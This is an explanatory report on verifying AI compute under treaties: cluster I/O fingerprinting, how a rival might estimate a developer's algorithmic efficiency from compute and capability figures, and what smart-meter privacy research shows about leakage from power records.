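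*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway on every link between a data center and the outside world. The gateway hashes the contents of each group of packets and sends the hash to the verifier through an optical fiber. A splitter in the fiber gives the operator an identical copy of the signal, so the operator can check that only hashes are leaving. The operator keeps the original data. Later, the verifier chooses some hashes at random, and the operator submits the matching data to a protected facility, which repeats the computation to see whether it produces the same traffic.

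Hashing protects the data only if the verifier can't guess it. If each hash covered a single token in a predictable wrapper, the verifier could hash all 200,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary and see which one matches. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialized chip could try 5.2 × 10²⁰ possibilities in a month. If about 1,000 tokens are plausible at each position, that is enough to guess a sequence of almost seven tokens. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing about a hundred packets together.

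Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, extends the idea to groups of a few hundred accelerators. The protected facility would be inside the operator's data center, so confidential data would never leave the site. It would contain at least three separate computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each would repeat the sampled work, and the facility would release a verdict only if their results matched. Checking 300 random samples would give a 95 percent chance of catching an operator that had misreported 1 percent of its workloads.

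To repeat a computation exactly, these computers need the model's weights, the batch sizes, the software versions and a record of how the operator divided the work among chips. The facility would therefore hold nearly every secret that a rival might otherwise try to infer from metadata. Neither design exists yet as a working system, and the room's security is one of the main things a prototype would have to test.

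Hashes also reveal some information about sizes and times. If each hash covers a fixed number of packets, the number of hashes shows how much data passed. For example, if each hash covers 150 packets of 1,500 bytes, copying a 140-gigabyte model file would produce about 622,000 hashes. A verifier that knew where the file began and ended could estimate its size very accurately by counting the hashes. The working draft suggests that operators might publish labels for ranges of hashes, such as "file download", to help the verifier choose what to check. Those labels would also show a rival where the file began and ended.

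Both designs delay the hashes slightly or send them in batches, which removes the fine timing that attacks on conversations depend on. Hourly and daily totals would remain visible, and they would show the busy periods and the number of tokens served. An earlier proposal by Cankaya would reveal more, because its taps would record packet headers as well as hashes. Headers contain addresses and often sizes, so on the compute network they would give a rival much of what Jiang and colleagues needed to reconstruct a training layout.

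The operator could hide the volume of traffic by making one hash of all the traffic in each fixed period, such as one minute. The verifier would then receive 1,440 hashes per day from every link, busy or idle. But each check would involve more data. For a unit sending 0.77 gigabits per second, the protected facility would have to reproduce about 5.8 gigabytes to check one minute of traffic.

Training is harder to monitor without leaking the model's size. The working draft offers two options. The verifier can treat the entire training cluster as one unit and tap only its outside links, which leaves the gradient exchange unrecorded, or it can tap the gradient exchange and record only random samples. Sampling a fixed share of the traffic still reveals its volume. With the same packet groups, a worker that sends 280 gigabytes per step would produce about 1.24 million hashes. If the tap kept one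 in a thousand, the verifier would receive about 1,240 per step, enough to estimate the volume to within about 3 percent, and more precisely after many steps. An operator could prevent this by having the tap keep a fixed number of samples per minute instead.

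## Estimating a rival's algorithmic efficiency from compute records and model capability

A rival that knows roughly how many operations went into a model can estimate the operator's algorithmic efficiency by testing the model's capability and comparing the two. No meter records this efficiency. It depends on training methods, which developers guard almost as closely as weights.

### Efficiency and effective compute

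The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines one model as more efficient than another if it reaches the same performance with less training or inference compute. This differs from utilization and from a chip's energy efficiency, the number of operations it performs per joule. Suppose two developers each use 10²⁶ operations for training. Newer chips would reduce the electricity a developer uses, and higher utilization would let it finish sooner on the same chips. Either way, if their models are equally capable, their algorithms are equally efficient.

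A rival can easily mistake high hardware utilization for algorithmic efficiency. If it counts chips and hours and assumes 40 percent utilization when the operator actually achieves 60 percent, it will underestimate the operator's computation by a third. It will then overestimate the efficiency of the operator's algorithms by a factor of 1.5.

Effective compute combines the amount of computation with the quality of the methods:

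$$E = A \times C,$$

where *C* is the number of operations and *A* is algorithmic efficiency relative to some reference method. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, use a more exact definition. If a new method needs only *C*/*f* operations to match what an old one achieves with *C*, its compute-equivalent gain is *f*.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold each year. Computation per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year and spending by about 2.5, which leaves a factor of about 2.7 a year for improvements in algorithmic efficiency.

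To compare itself with the operator, the rival would calculate

$$\frac{A_{\text{operator}}}{A_{\text{rival}}} = \frac{E_{\text{operator}}}{E_{\text{rival}}} \times \frac{C_{\text{rival}}}{C_{\text{operator}}}.$$

Suppose the rival spent 6 × 10²⁶ operations on its own best model, and the operator's equally capable model seems to have taken 2 × 10²⁶. Equal capability implies equal effective compute, so the operator appears to be three times as efficient. That conclusion rests on four premises:

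1. The meter's record shows how many operations the operator performed.
2. Those operations went into one particular model.
3. Outsiders can measure the model's capability.
4. Any difference that remains comes from better methods.

Under the fourth premise, efficiency is what remains after the rival accounts for computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this approach to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that growth in capital and labor cannot explain. Economists usually attribute the residual to technology, but it also contains everything they measured badly or left out. An estimate of the operator's efficiency would likewise include the rival's measurement errors and omissions.

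The first premise is the least problematic. Kimpson and colleagues showed that the same energy can power different numbers of operations, but the resulting error is modest if the operator is honest and uses a known number format.

### Which computation belongs to the model

A data center's total computation includes experiments, failed runs, work for customers and training for other models, so a rival who attributes all of it to one model can greatly overestimate that model's training compute. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 puts the training at 2.788 million GPU hours on a cluster of 2,048 chips, excluding earlier research and experiments. The training would have kept the cluster busy for about 57 days. If the chips were in use all year, attributing the whole year's computation to V3 would overstate its training compute by a factor of more than six.

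The developer or another company may also have done some of the relevant computation elsewhere. In distillation, a developer trains a model to imitate a larger one, the teacher, so the new model benefits from the computation that went into the teacher. Training on synthetic data, meaning text that other models generated, can have the same effect.

Microsoft's Phi-4 shows how large the resulting error can be. Microsoft trained the 14-billion-parameter model on about 10 trillion tokens, including a lot of synthetic data from larger models. This took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations, roughly 1/45 of what Meta used for its 405-billion-parameter Llama model, released less than five months earlier. Yet Epoch AI gives Phi-4 a slightly higher capability score, 131 compared with 129. A rival who knew only the compute and the scores would conclude that Microsoft was about 45 times as efficient as Meta.

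Reinforcement learning also complicates the accounting. DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further, largely with reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI scored V3 at 133 and R1 at 140. The phases of this training in which the model generates answers may look like inference in a power record. A rival who counted only the stretches with the regular rhythm of training might omit this computation and attribute the whole improvement to better methods.

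Developers may eventually publish some of the missing information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to follow how laboratories allocate their compute, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. Anthropic also plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures. These disclosures would reduce a rival's need to use the meter to work out which computation belongs to which model.

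### How well outsiders can measure capability

Anyone with access to a released model can give it tests. Single tests soon become too easy to distinguish the best models, so Epoch AI combines many of them into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It represents the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

$$s_{mb} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(k_m-d_b)}},$$

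where *k* is the model's capability, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Two models can therefore share a scale even if nobody gave them exactly the same tests.

Epoch AI reports that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* cites a later figure of 16.6. The scores have margins of error. For example, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 162.5, with a 90 percent interval from 159.3 to 165.8.

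If 14 points correspond to a year of progress, and effective compute grows tenfold in a year, an error of 3.2 points corresponds to a factor of about 1.7 in effective compute. This conversion is rough because part of the recent rise came from models spending more computation on each answer.

That extra computation makes it harder to say what a model's capability is. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 158.7 on the index, while GPT-5.5 Pro, a version that works longer on each problem, scores 161.7. A rival who tests the Pro version but counts only training compute will overestimate how efficiently the model was trained.

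A combined index also merges different skills. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released from October 2022 to March 2025. They found that methods that had spread across the industry multiplied effective compute by 7.5 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and by 11 on difficult mathematics problems. An operator that concentrates on mathematics may look very efficient to a rival whose tests emphasize it but ordinary to other rivals.

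Small differences in scores also correspond to large differences in compute. In the MMLU-Pro results, using ten times as much training compute raised the logarithm of a model's odds of answering correctly by 0.79. At that rate, improving from 75 to 80 percent correct is equivalent to using 2.3 times as much compute.

### What perplexity adds

A different measure tests how well a model predicts text at the end of pretraining. If the model assigns probability *p* to each token that actually comes next, its loss over *N* tokens is

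$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i,$$

and its perplexity is *e* raised to that power. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. Lower is better.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released the company's measurements and proposed using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan (2026) responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He released Anthropic's loss curve but argued that loss leaves out reinforcement learning.

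Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI models shows how much it leaves out. The table lists OpenAI's losses beside scores from Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, but their scores differ by about a year's progress at the frontier. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so most of the gains in that period came after pretraining.

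Ivanov found a similar effect by running 19 open models with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Among models with the same perplexity, index scores rose by 6.9 points a year with newer releases, about half the rate of the open frontier as a whole.

Perplexity is useful to a rival because it separates pretraining from everything that follows. If the power record shows how much computation went into pretraining, the rival can compare that with the loss and leave out reinforcement learning. At present this works mainly for open models, which the rival can run itself. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, and The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that their scales are not comparable, though the slopes are.

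An agreement that required developers to report loss on a common test would remove that obstacle. A perplexity limit and a power meter might each reveal little about algorithmic efficiency, but together they would show a rival how much compute a stage of training used and what result it produced. Negotiators who want both should therefore assess what the two would reveal in combination.

### What else looks like a better method

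Even when the figures for compute and capability are perfect, a difference in efficiency between two developers may come from shared progress rather than a secret method. Methods improve across the industry, so a newer model usually needs less compute than an older one of the same capability. The rival has to subtract this progress, and estimates of its speed vary widely.

In the best-known estimate, Ho and colleagues (2024) calculated from 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023 that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold per year for published estimates of efficiency gains. The table compares that range with several individual results.

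| Source | Efficiency gain per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7 times (1.8 to 6.3) | Language models from 2012 to 2023 |
| Mertens and colleagues | 3 to 4 times | Progress shared by all developers, 2022 to 2025 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) | 3.2 times (1.5 to 6.8) | Prices of open models at a fixed test score, adjusted for cheaper hardware |
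| *The Closing Window* | 3 to 60 times | Range of published estimates |

If the operator's model came out six months after the rival's, 3-fold shared progress per year would explain a 1.7-fold gap. 60-fold progress per year would explain a 7.7-fold gap, more than twice the apparent advantage in the example.

Gundlach and colleagues found a deeper problem with Ho's estimate, which implies a total efficiency gain of 22,000-fold. At small scale, the innovations they tested and improvements from the wider literature together explained a gain of less than 100-fold. When they trained small models with and without individual innovations, most of the innovations cut the computation needed by less than half.

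Most of the missing gain appeared only in larger training runs. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times more computation than the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times more to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the largest runs of 2017 gave a factor of 77. So the gain from a method depends on how much computation the developer uses.

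In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers. Mixture-of-experts designs might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. A rival with a smaller cluster could use the same methods as the operator and still seem less efficient.

Better data can also be mistaken for better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of each year's public methods and data from 2019 to 2025. Data improvements made training 12 times more efficient, while changes to the model and training procedure made it 3.7 times more efficient. The gain from data may be smaller in large models, which can tolerate worse data. But a rival who saw only the combined gain would not know whether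 to hire algorithm researchers or collect better text.

Commercial decisions can also make an efficient developer look wasteful in a record of training compute. For a given training budget, there is a best balance between model size and amount of data. Many developers choose a smaller model and train it for much longer, which can save money overall because a smaller model costs less to run. Patel and Han write that frontier models may use up to 100 times more data for their size than that balance suggests.

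### An error budget

The uncertainties can be combined in a rough calculation. It uses these assumptions:

- **Energy to operations:** a factor of 1.5. The A100 tests suggest an error of up to 1.4 for 16-bit work, and overhead adds a little more.
- **Share of compute in the final run:** a factor of 3. This would fit a rival who guesses 30 percent when the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 90 percent.
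- **Capability to compute:** a factor of 2, slightly more than the margin of error in the index implies.
- **Independence:** each factor is one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, so the truth lies within it about two-thirds of the time, and the errors are unrelated.

The combined factor is then

$$\exp\sqrt{(\ln 1.5)^2+(\ln 3)^2+(\ln 2)^2}\approx 3.9.$$

An apparent threefold advantage could easily be anything from a small disadvantage to a twelvefold lead. If the rival can pick out the final run from schedule records, the factor-of-3 uncertainty disappears and the total uncertainty falls to a factor of about 2.2. The likely range for the same threefold estimate is then 1.3 to 6.7 times.

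The results of Mertens and colleagues suggest that a factor of 2 for capability may be too small. After they allowed for compute, release date and developer, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. If the distribution is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, one standard deviation is a factor of about 4.3. Their sample mixes small, specialized models with large, general ones, so the spread between two frontier models is probably narrower.

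The last column of the table gives the chance that the operator would appear at least three times as efficient as another developer when the two are equally efficient.

| Case | Share of compute | Capability to compute | Combined factor | Chance of a false threefold lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy record only | 3 | 2 | 3.9 | 21% |
| Schedule isolates the final run | 1 | 2 | 2.2 | 9% |
| Schedule isolates most of it | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 11% |
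| Energy record only, wider capability error | 3 | 4.3 | 6.5 | 28% |
| Schedule isolates the final run, wider capability error | 1 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 23% |

The third case may be the most realistic. A schedule can show when a long pretraining run began and ended, but it would leave out computation used for a teacher model or synthetic data.

A rival might do somewhat better by comparing the operator's successive models. If the errors in energy and in the share of compute stay the same from year to year, they cancel. The capability error still applies to each of the two models, which gives a combined error of about a factor of 2.7. This comparison could reveal that an operator's methods had started to improve much faster, even if the rival could not tell how good they were. It would fail if the operator shifted computation from experiments to final runs between models.

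People with far better access still get wide ranges. METR spent 11 weeks with internal data and found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the result varied from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other laboratories.

### What an efficiency estimate is worth

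A rival can infer from a threefold advantage that better methods exist, but not what they are. By Amodei's figures, most improvements multiply efficiency by about 1.2, so six of them could produce the advantage, as could one larger discovery or better data. The rival also can't assume that the gains from its own improvements would multiply together. When Gundlach and colleagues combined several innovations, the total gain was 7.9 times, not the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the individual gains.

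Still, knowing that a better method exists can change what a developer does. A laboratory that believes there is little left to gain from pretraining may move its researchers to other work. If it learned that a competitor had reached the same capability with a third of the compute, it would have a reason to keep looking for improvements. The compute figure would be more useful with a date, because the laboratory could compare it with the competitor's hiring, publications and changes in training schedule.

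The effect on an agreement could be larger. Suppose a treaty limits both states to runs of 10²⁶ operations. If one state's developers are three times as efficient, the same limit gives them three times the effective compute, equal to about a year of shared algorithmic progress at the rates most studies find. If the other state learned this, it might demand a higher limit for itself or refuse to sign. The leading state might refuse to sign to keep its advantage hidden. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that verification could uncover unknown properties of models and so advance one side's capabilities more than the other's.

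An inaccurate estimate could do the same damage. In the calculation based on an energy record alone, there is about a one-in-five chance that one of two equal states will appear to have a threefold lead. A government that wanted a reason to reject a treaty might cite that lead without giving much weight to the uncertainty in the estimate.

But the parties also need to know roughly how fast efficiency is improving. *The Closing Window* argues that compute thresholds would have to fall as dangerous models became possible with less computation. If efficiency triples in a year, a limit of 10²⁵ operations must fall to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ to exclude the same capability. If it improves 60-fold in a year, the top of the published range, the limit must fall to about 1.7 × 10²³. An agreement could therefore require developers to disclose the general rate of progress, without treating that disclosure as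 leakage.

The main reply to these worries is that rivals already know roughly how efficient their competitors are. Open developers publish how much compute they use, and outsiders estimate other developers' chip stocks. Prices offer another clue, but a poor one, because they also reflect cheaper hardware and smaller models that cost less to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites falls of 9 to 900 times a year in the price of a given capability.

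The reaction to OpenAI's disclosure partly supports the reply. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. The pseudonymous gw argued in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that public information largely explained the acceleration. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president had described a model from about March 2026 as the product of two years of research. But gw offered this explanation after seeing the curve, and explaining a known result is much easier than predicting it. Pachocki, who had to decide whether to publish, acknowledged that the figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but judged that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this disadvantage.

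The information a treaty meter would add can be measured as leakage in bits. Assume that without a meter, the rival's estimate of the final run's compute is uncertain by a factor of 4. Combining this with a factor of 2 for capability makes the total uncertainty about efficiency a factor of 4.7. Replacing the outside estimate of compute with one from the energy record reduces the total to 3.9, a leak of about 0.2 bits. Adding the schedule of when large runs start and stop reduces it to 2.2, a leak of about one bit. An operator worried about revealing its algorithmic efficiency therefore has more reason to hide this schedule than its annual energy use.

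## What smart-meter research found about power records and privacy

Household smart meters create the same basic problem as treaty meters, and researchers have studied them for much longer. A utility needs readings to bill customers, match supply to demand and find faults. The same readings can show when people are at home and what they are doing. Giaconi, Gündüz and Poor (2018), in *Privacy-Aware Smart Metering*, add that readings can also expose business secrets. For example, a data center's power use could reveal the state of the business to competitors.

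### Separating appliances from one total

Load disaggregation means working out from a single meter which appliances ran, and when. Hart (1992), in *Nonintrusive appliance load monitoring*, described a device that does this from the current and voltage where the supply enters a building, with no sensor on any appliance. The simplest method looks for sudden steps in the total. In this invented example, a home draws a steady 60 watts until two appliances switch on:

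| Time | Total (watts) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 6:59 | 60 | |
| 7:00 | 180 | +120 |
| 7:02 | 2,180 | +2,000 |
| 7:05 | 180 | −2,000 |
| 7:15 | 60 | −120 |

A program pairs each rise in power with a later fall of the same size. The 2,000-watt rise and fall are three minutes apart and probably came from a kettle, which used 100 watt-hours. The 120-watt rise and fall are 15 minutes apart and probably came from a refrigerator, which used 30 watt-hours. The method works poorly when two appliances draw the same power or switch at the same moment, or when an appliance's power changes gradually.

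A meter that recorded only the average for the quarter hour would show 580 watts. A 520-watt heater running the whole time would produce the same reading.

Hart also wrote *Residential Energy Monitoring and Computerized Surveillance via Utility Power Flows*, which warned that the technique had significant potential for abuse, although it could help avoid energy crises.

According to *Lightweight Low-Frequency Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring via Karhunen-Loève Feature Distillation* (2026), deep learning now separates appliances more accurately than traditional signal processing. Many researchers work with readings taken seconds to minutes apart, because many installed meters don't provide them more often. Current methods may therefore work at intervals that were too long for the methods of the 1990s.

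### Daily routines and television programs

In *Private Memoirs of a Smart Meter* (2010), Molina-Markham, Shenoy and colleagues recorded the total power use of three homes every second for two months. A standard clustering program grouped similar stretches of the record without knowing what appliances the homes contained. The researchers then removed the appliances that run by themselves, which they recognized from periods when nobody was home. The remaining power use showed when people were in the house, when they slept and when they ate. The researchers traced the power used during one breakfast to a stove, a coffee maker, a toaster and two computer screens.

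To name these appliances, the researchers needed diaries that the residents kept for at least three days. They gave no overall accuracy rate, so the study shows what a one-second record can reveal but not how reliably. When they reduced the breakfast record to one reading every 30 seconds, it revealed little about the separate appliances. When thieves broke into one researcher's car, the full record also showed exactly when the motion-activated lights in the carport came on, which nobody had planned to measure.

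In *Multimedia Content Identification Through Smart Meter Power Usage Profiles* (2012), Greveler, Glösekötter and colleagues tried to identify what a household was watching from meter readings taken every two seconds. The living-room television dimmed its backlight in dark scenes, so it drew about 70 watts less for a black picture than for a white one. The researchers predicted the power draw for every frame of a film from its brightness, then averaged the predictions over each two-second interval. For the first five minutes of three productions, the correlation between predicted and measured power was 0.93 to 0.98.

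They then searched the power record for matches with a library of 653 films and programs, cut into five-minute segments. The paper's text reports that the best settings identified 11 of 12 segments with one false match, but its results table lists 8 of 12 with no false matches for the same settings. On days of ordinary activity in a home with four residents, the search produced an average of 35.5 false matches. Requiring two segments of the same film to match removed these false matches in the tests.

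The attack's success also depended on the television and the program. One of the six sets tested gave no usable signal, and another's power use varied by only 1.5 watts. News and talk shows were hard to identify from a library because their brightness barely changes. *Identification of TV Channel Watching from Smart Meter Data Using Energy Disaggregation* later reported up to 93.6 percent accuracy, but it assumed about 20 possible channels, one television on at a time and no delay between the broadcast and the recording. Both experiments used closed-set identification, which picks a match from a known set of candidates, and they worked because anyone can get a copy of the film or the broadcast.

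Greveler and colleagues also found that the meter company's server held the full two-second record, while its website showed customers averaged data. This matters for any reporting rule, because the researchers could download the full record with their own program. The meter also sent its readings over the internet unencrypted, although the company's contract promised encryption.

### Longer intervals between readings

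The simplest remedy is to take or report fewer readings. *Influence of Data Granularity on Smart Meter Privacy* (Eibl and Engel, 2015) found that an appliance starts to become harder to detect when the interval between readings exceeds half the time the appliance is on. This is because each reading averages power over its interval. If a kettle runs for three minutes and each reading covers 90 seconds or less, at least one reading falls entirely within those three minutes and shows the kettle's full power. With longer intervals, every reading may include time when the kettle is off. An earlier study, *Influence of data granularity on nonintrusive appliance load monitoring* (2014), found that longer intervals mainly cause a program to miss events, though the program could still estimate the size of the power changes fairly reliably.

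Facts that don't depend on short events are much harder to hide. In *The Impact of Temporal Granularity on Socio-Demographic Inference from Household Load Profiles*, Radovanovic, Schirl and colleagues (2026) used a year of readings from 1,208 Austrian homes. They trained programs to predict eight facts about each household from a single week of data, with readings at intervals from 15 minutes to seven days. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

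Lengthening the interval between readings from 15 minutes to an hour made little difference. The score for recognizing a household with more than two residents fell from 0.57 to 0.54. Most scores dropped considerably between two hours and a day, then leveled off beyond a day. The score for recognizing an apartment, a large home or a heat pump fell from about 0.65 at 15 minutes to about 0.36 at the longest intervals, still well above guessing. A large home uses more energy in a week than a small one, and averaging readings within the week doesn't hide that. Detecting swimming pool use depended more on when the power was drawn.

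An agreement that doubled or quadrupled the time between meter readings might lose useful data and gain almost no privacy. The loss can be substantial, since a utility can bill from monthly totals but can't use them to charge more at peak hours or forecast tomorrow's demand.

### Adding households together

Another remedy is to give the utility only the total for a group of homes, which the meters can compute without revealing any home's reading to anyone. Each meter adds a secret random number, called a mask, to its reading, and the group chooses the masks so that they sum to zero. If three homes use 2, 5 and 3 kilowatts and their masks are 40, −15 and −25, the utility receives 42, −10 and −22. None of these numbers reveals a home's consumption, but they add up to the correct total of 10 kilowatts.

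Homomorphic encryption achieves the same result by letting a computer combine encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In a common version,

$$E(x_1)\cdot E(x_2) = E(x_1 + x_2),$$

where *E* is the encryption of a reading. The utility multiplies the encrypted readings and decrypts only the product. Masks have a practical weakness that this method can avoid: if one meter fails to report, the others' masks no longer cancel and the total is wrong.

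Neither method protects a household if the total reveals information about it. During the British rollout of smart meters, an industry body concluded that adding together the readings of just two homes gave enough privacy. *Two Is Not Enough* (Buescher, Boukoros and colleagues, 2017) tested this with data from 707 American homes. A simulated attacker received one day's readings from each of two homes, along with the total for a group that contained only one of them, and had to identify which home was in the group. The attacker looked for peaks that appeared in both a home's readings and the total, and compared the shapes of the two records around those peaks.

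| Homes in the total | Correct guesses, with 15-minute readings |
|---|---|
| 2 | 97% |
| 23 | 75% |
| 92 | 60% |
| 258 | 55% |

Random guessing would be right half the time. The attacker here knows a home's exact consumption for that day, which a utility normally wouldn't, but Buescher and colleagues point out that a utility may know something close to it from past records and bills. In groups of ten or more homes, longer intervals changed the results only slightly. Appliances with high peaks were the easiest to detect, and an electric furnace was detectable even in the combined consumption of more than ten homes.

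The utility also can't work out each home's bill from a group total. Molina-Markham and colleagues propose billing with a zero-knowledge proof, a way to prove a statement is true without revealing anything else. The meter calculates the bill from its detailed readings, then answers a series of challenges from the utility. A meter that reports the correct bill can answer all of them. If a meter reporting a false bill had a 50 percent chance of passing each challenge, its chance of passing 20 would be about one in a million. The utility learns the correct bill but not when the household used the electricity.

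### Adding random noise

Differential privacy limits how much any one household can affect the published result. Let *D* and *D′* be two sets of readings that differ only in one household's data. A randomized procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

With ε at 0.1, for example, one household's data can make any given result at most about 11 percent more likely. The guarantee holds regardless of what the attacker already knows or how the attacker analyzes the results.

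Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced this definition in 2006, together with a simple way to satisfy it, the Laplace mechanism. It publishes the true answer *f*(*D*) plus a random number η drawn from the distribution

$$p(\eta) = \frac{\varepsilon}{2\Delta}\,e^{-\varepsilon|\eta|/\Delta}.$$

Here Δ, the sensitivity, is the most that one household's data can change the answer. Changing that data shifts the curve by at most Δ, which changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*^ε, as the definition requires.

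Suppose 1,000 homes draw about 608 kilowatts in total, based on the average home in the Austrian survey, and no home can draw more than 10 kilowatts. With ε at 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 28 kilowatts, less than 5 percent of the total, which would be acceptable for many purposes.

But privacy losses add up over repeated readings. A meter that reports every 15 minutes produces 96 readings a day, and at an ε of 0.5 each, their combined ε is 48, which guarantees almost no privacy. To keep the whole day at 0.5, the utility would have to add noise with a standard deviation of about 2,700 kilowatts to every reading, more than four times the true total. More careful accounting lowers this figure if the utility accepts a slightly weaker guarantee, but a meter that reports for years will still exceed any fixed limit on total privacy loss. Giaconi and colleagues add that noisy readings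 make it harder for a utility to detect outages and theft or produce accurate bills. An attacker can also avoid the noise by putting another sensor on the line outside the house.

### Hiding the load behind a battery

A battery changes what the home draws from the grid, and the meter still reports that draw accurately, so an attacker would learn nothing more from an extra sensor on the street. If the battery could keep the draw perfectly constant, the record would reveal only the household's long-term average.

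Home batteries are rarely powerful enough to hide short peaks in power use, which tend to reveal the most about what people are doing. Giaconi and colleagues write that a battery storing 4 kilowatt-hours can typically deliver 1,000 to 2,000 watts. At 1,500 watts, it would only shrink the kettle's 2,000-watt step to 500 watts. A battery drained to hide an evening's cooking also has to recharge before it can hide anything else, and constant cycling wears it out.

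Some researchers measure a battery's success by the average squared difference between the grid supply *Y* and a constant target *W*:

$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\left[(Y_t - W)^2\right].$$

A low value can be misleading, because even a small, regular wave keeps its frequency.

### The trade-off between privacy and accuracy

Sankar, Rajagopalan and colleagues (2013), in *Smart Meter Privacy*, looked for a measure of leakage that would not depend on today's methods of analysis, since future ones might extract more. They considered a meter that releases altered readings *X̂* in place of the true readings *X*, while the household wants to hide some activity *Y*. For *n* readings, the leakage *L* and the distortion *D* are

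$$L=\frac{1}{n}I(Y^n;\hat X^n),\qquad D=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\left[(X_k-\hat X_k)^2\right].$$

*I*, called mutual information, is again the reduction in uncertainty. The problem is to find the lowest possible leakage for a given distortion.

Their solution treats each frequency in the record separately. Appliances that people switch on and off, such as kettles, reveal the most. Those that run all the time, such as refrigerators, act as natural noise. At frequencies where the steady appliances are stronger, the meter doesn't need to alter anything. Elsewhere, the leakage at each frequency is

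$$\frac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{F_i}{F_c+\sigma^2+\delta},$$

where *F*ᵢ and *F*꜀ are the signal strengths of the intermittent and steady appliances, σ² is measurement noise and δ is the distortion the meter adds. If *F*ᵢ is 16 and the steady appliances and noise together are 2, the trade-off looks like this:

| Added distortion | Leakage (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 0.5 |
| 14 | 0 |

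The first half bit of privacy requires 2 units of distortion, the next requires 4, and the last requires 8. Complete secrecy therefore adds a disproportionate amount of distortion, and the household and the utility have to negotiate how much distortion to accept in exchange for privacy.

The result assumes that the meter can perfectly detect which appliances have switched on or off and that the readings follow a bell-shaped distribution, but real loads are much spikier. Mean squared error is also a crude measure of usefulness, because it scores a harmless error the same as one that hides the only event the utility cares about.

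### How law settled the balance

The leading American case began in Naperville, Illinois, where the city owns the electric utility. The city replaced meters that gave one reading a month with smart meters that recorded consumption every 15 minutes, and a group of residents sued. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit ruled that collecting this data was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable government searches. The judges reasoned that the readings revealed what happened inside people's homes.

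But the judges found the search reasonable. The city collected the data to run its utility, not to investigate crimes, and its policy was to refuse the police access without a warrant or court order. The meters were also expected to make the grid cheaper and more reliable. The judges added that their conclusion might change if a city took readings more often, or if the police or officials outside the utility could get the data more easily. They had no experiment showing that readings every 15 minutes were safe, so their reasoning relied heavily on the restrictions on access.

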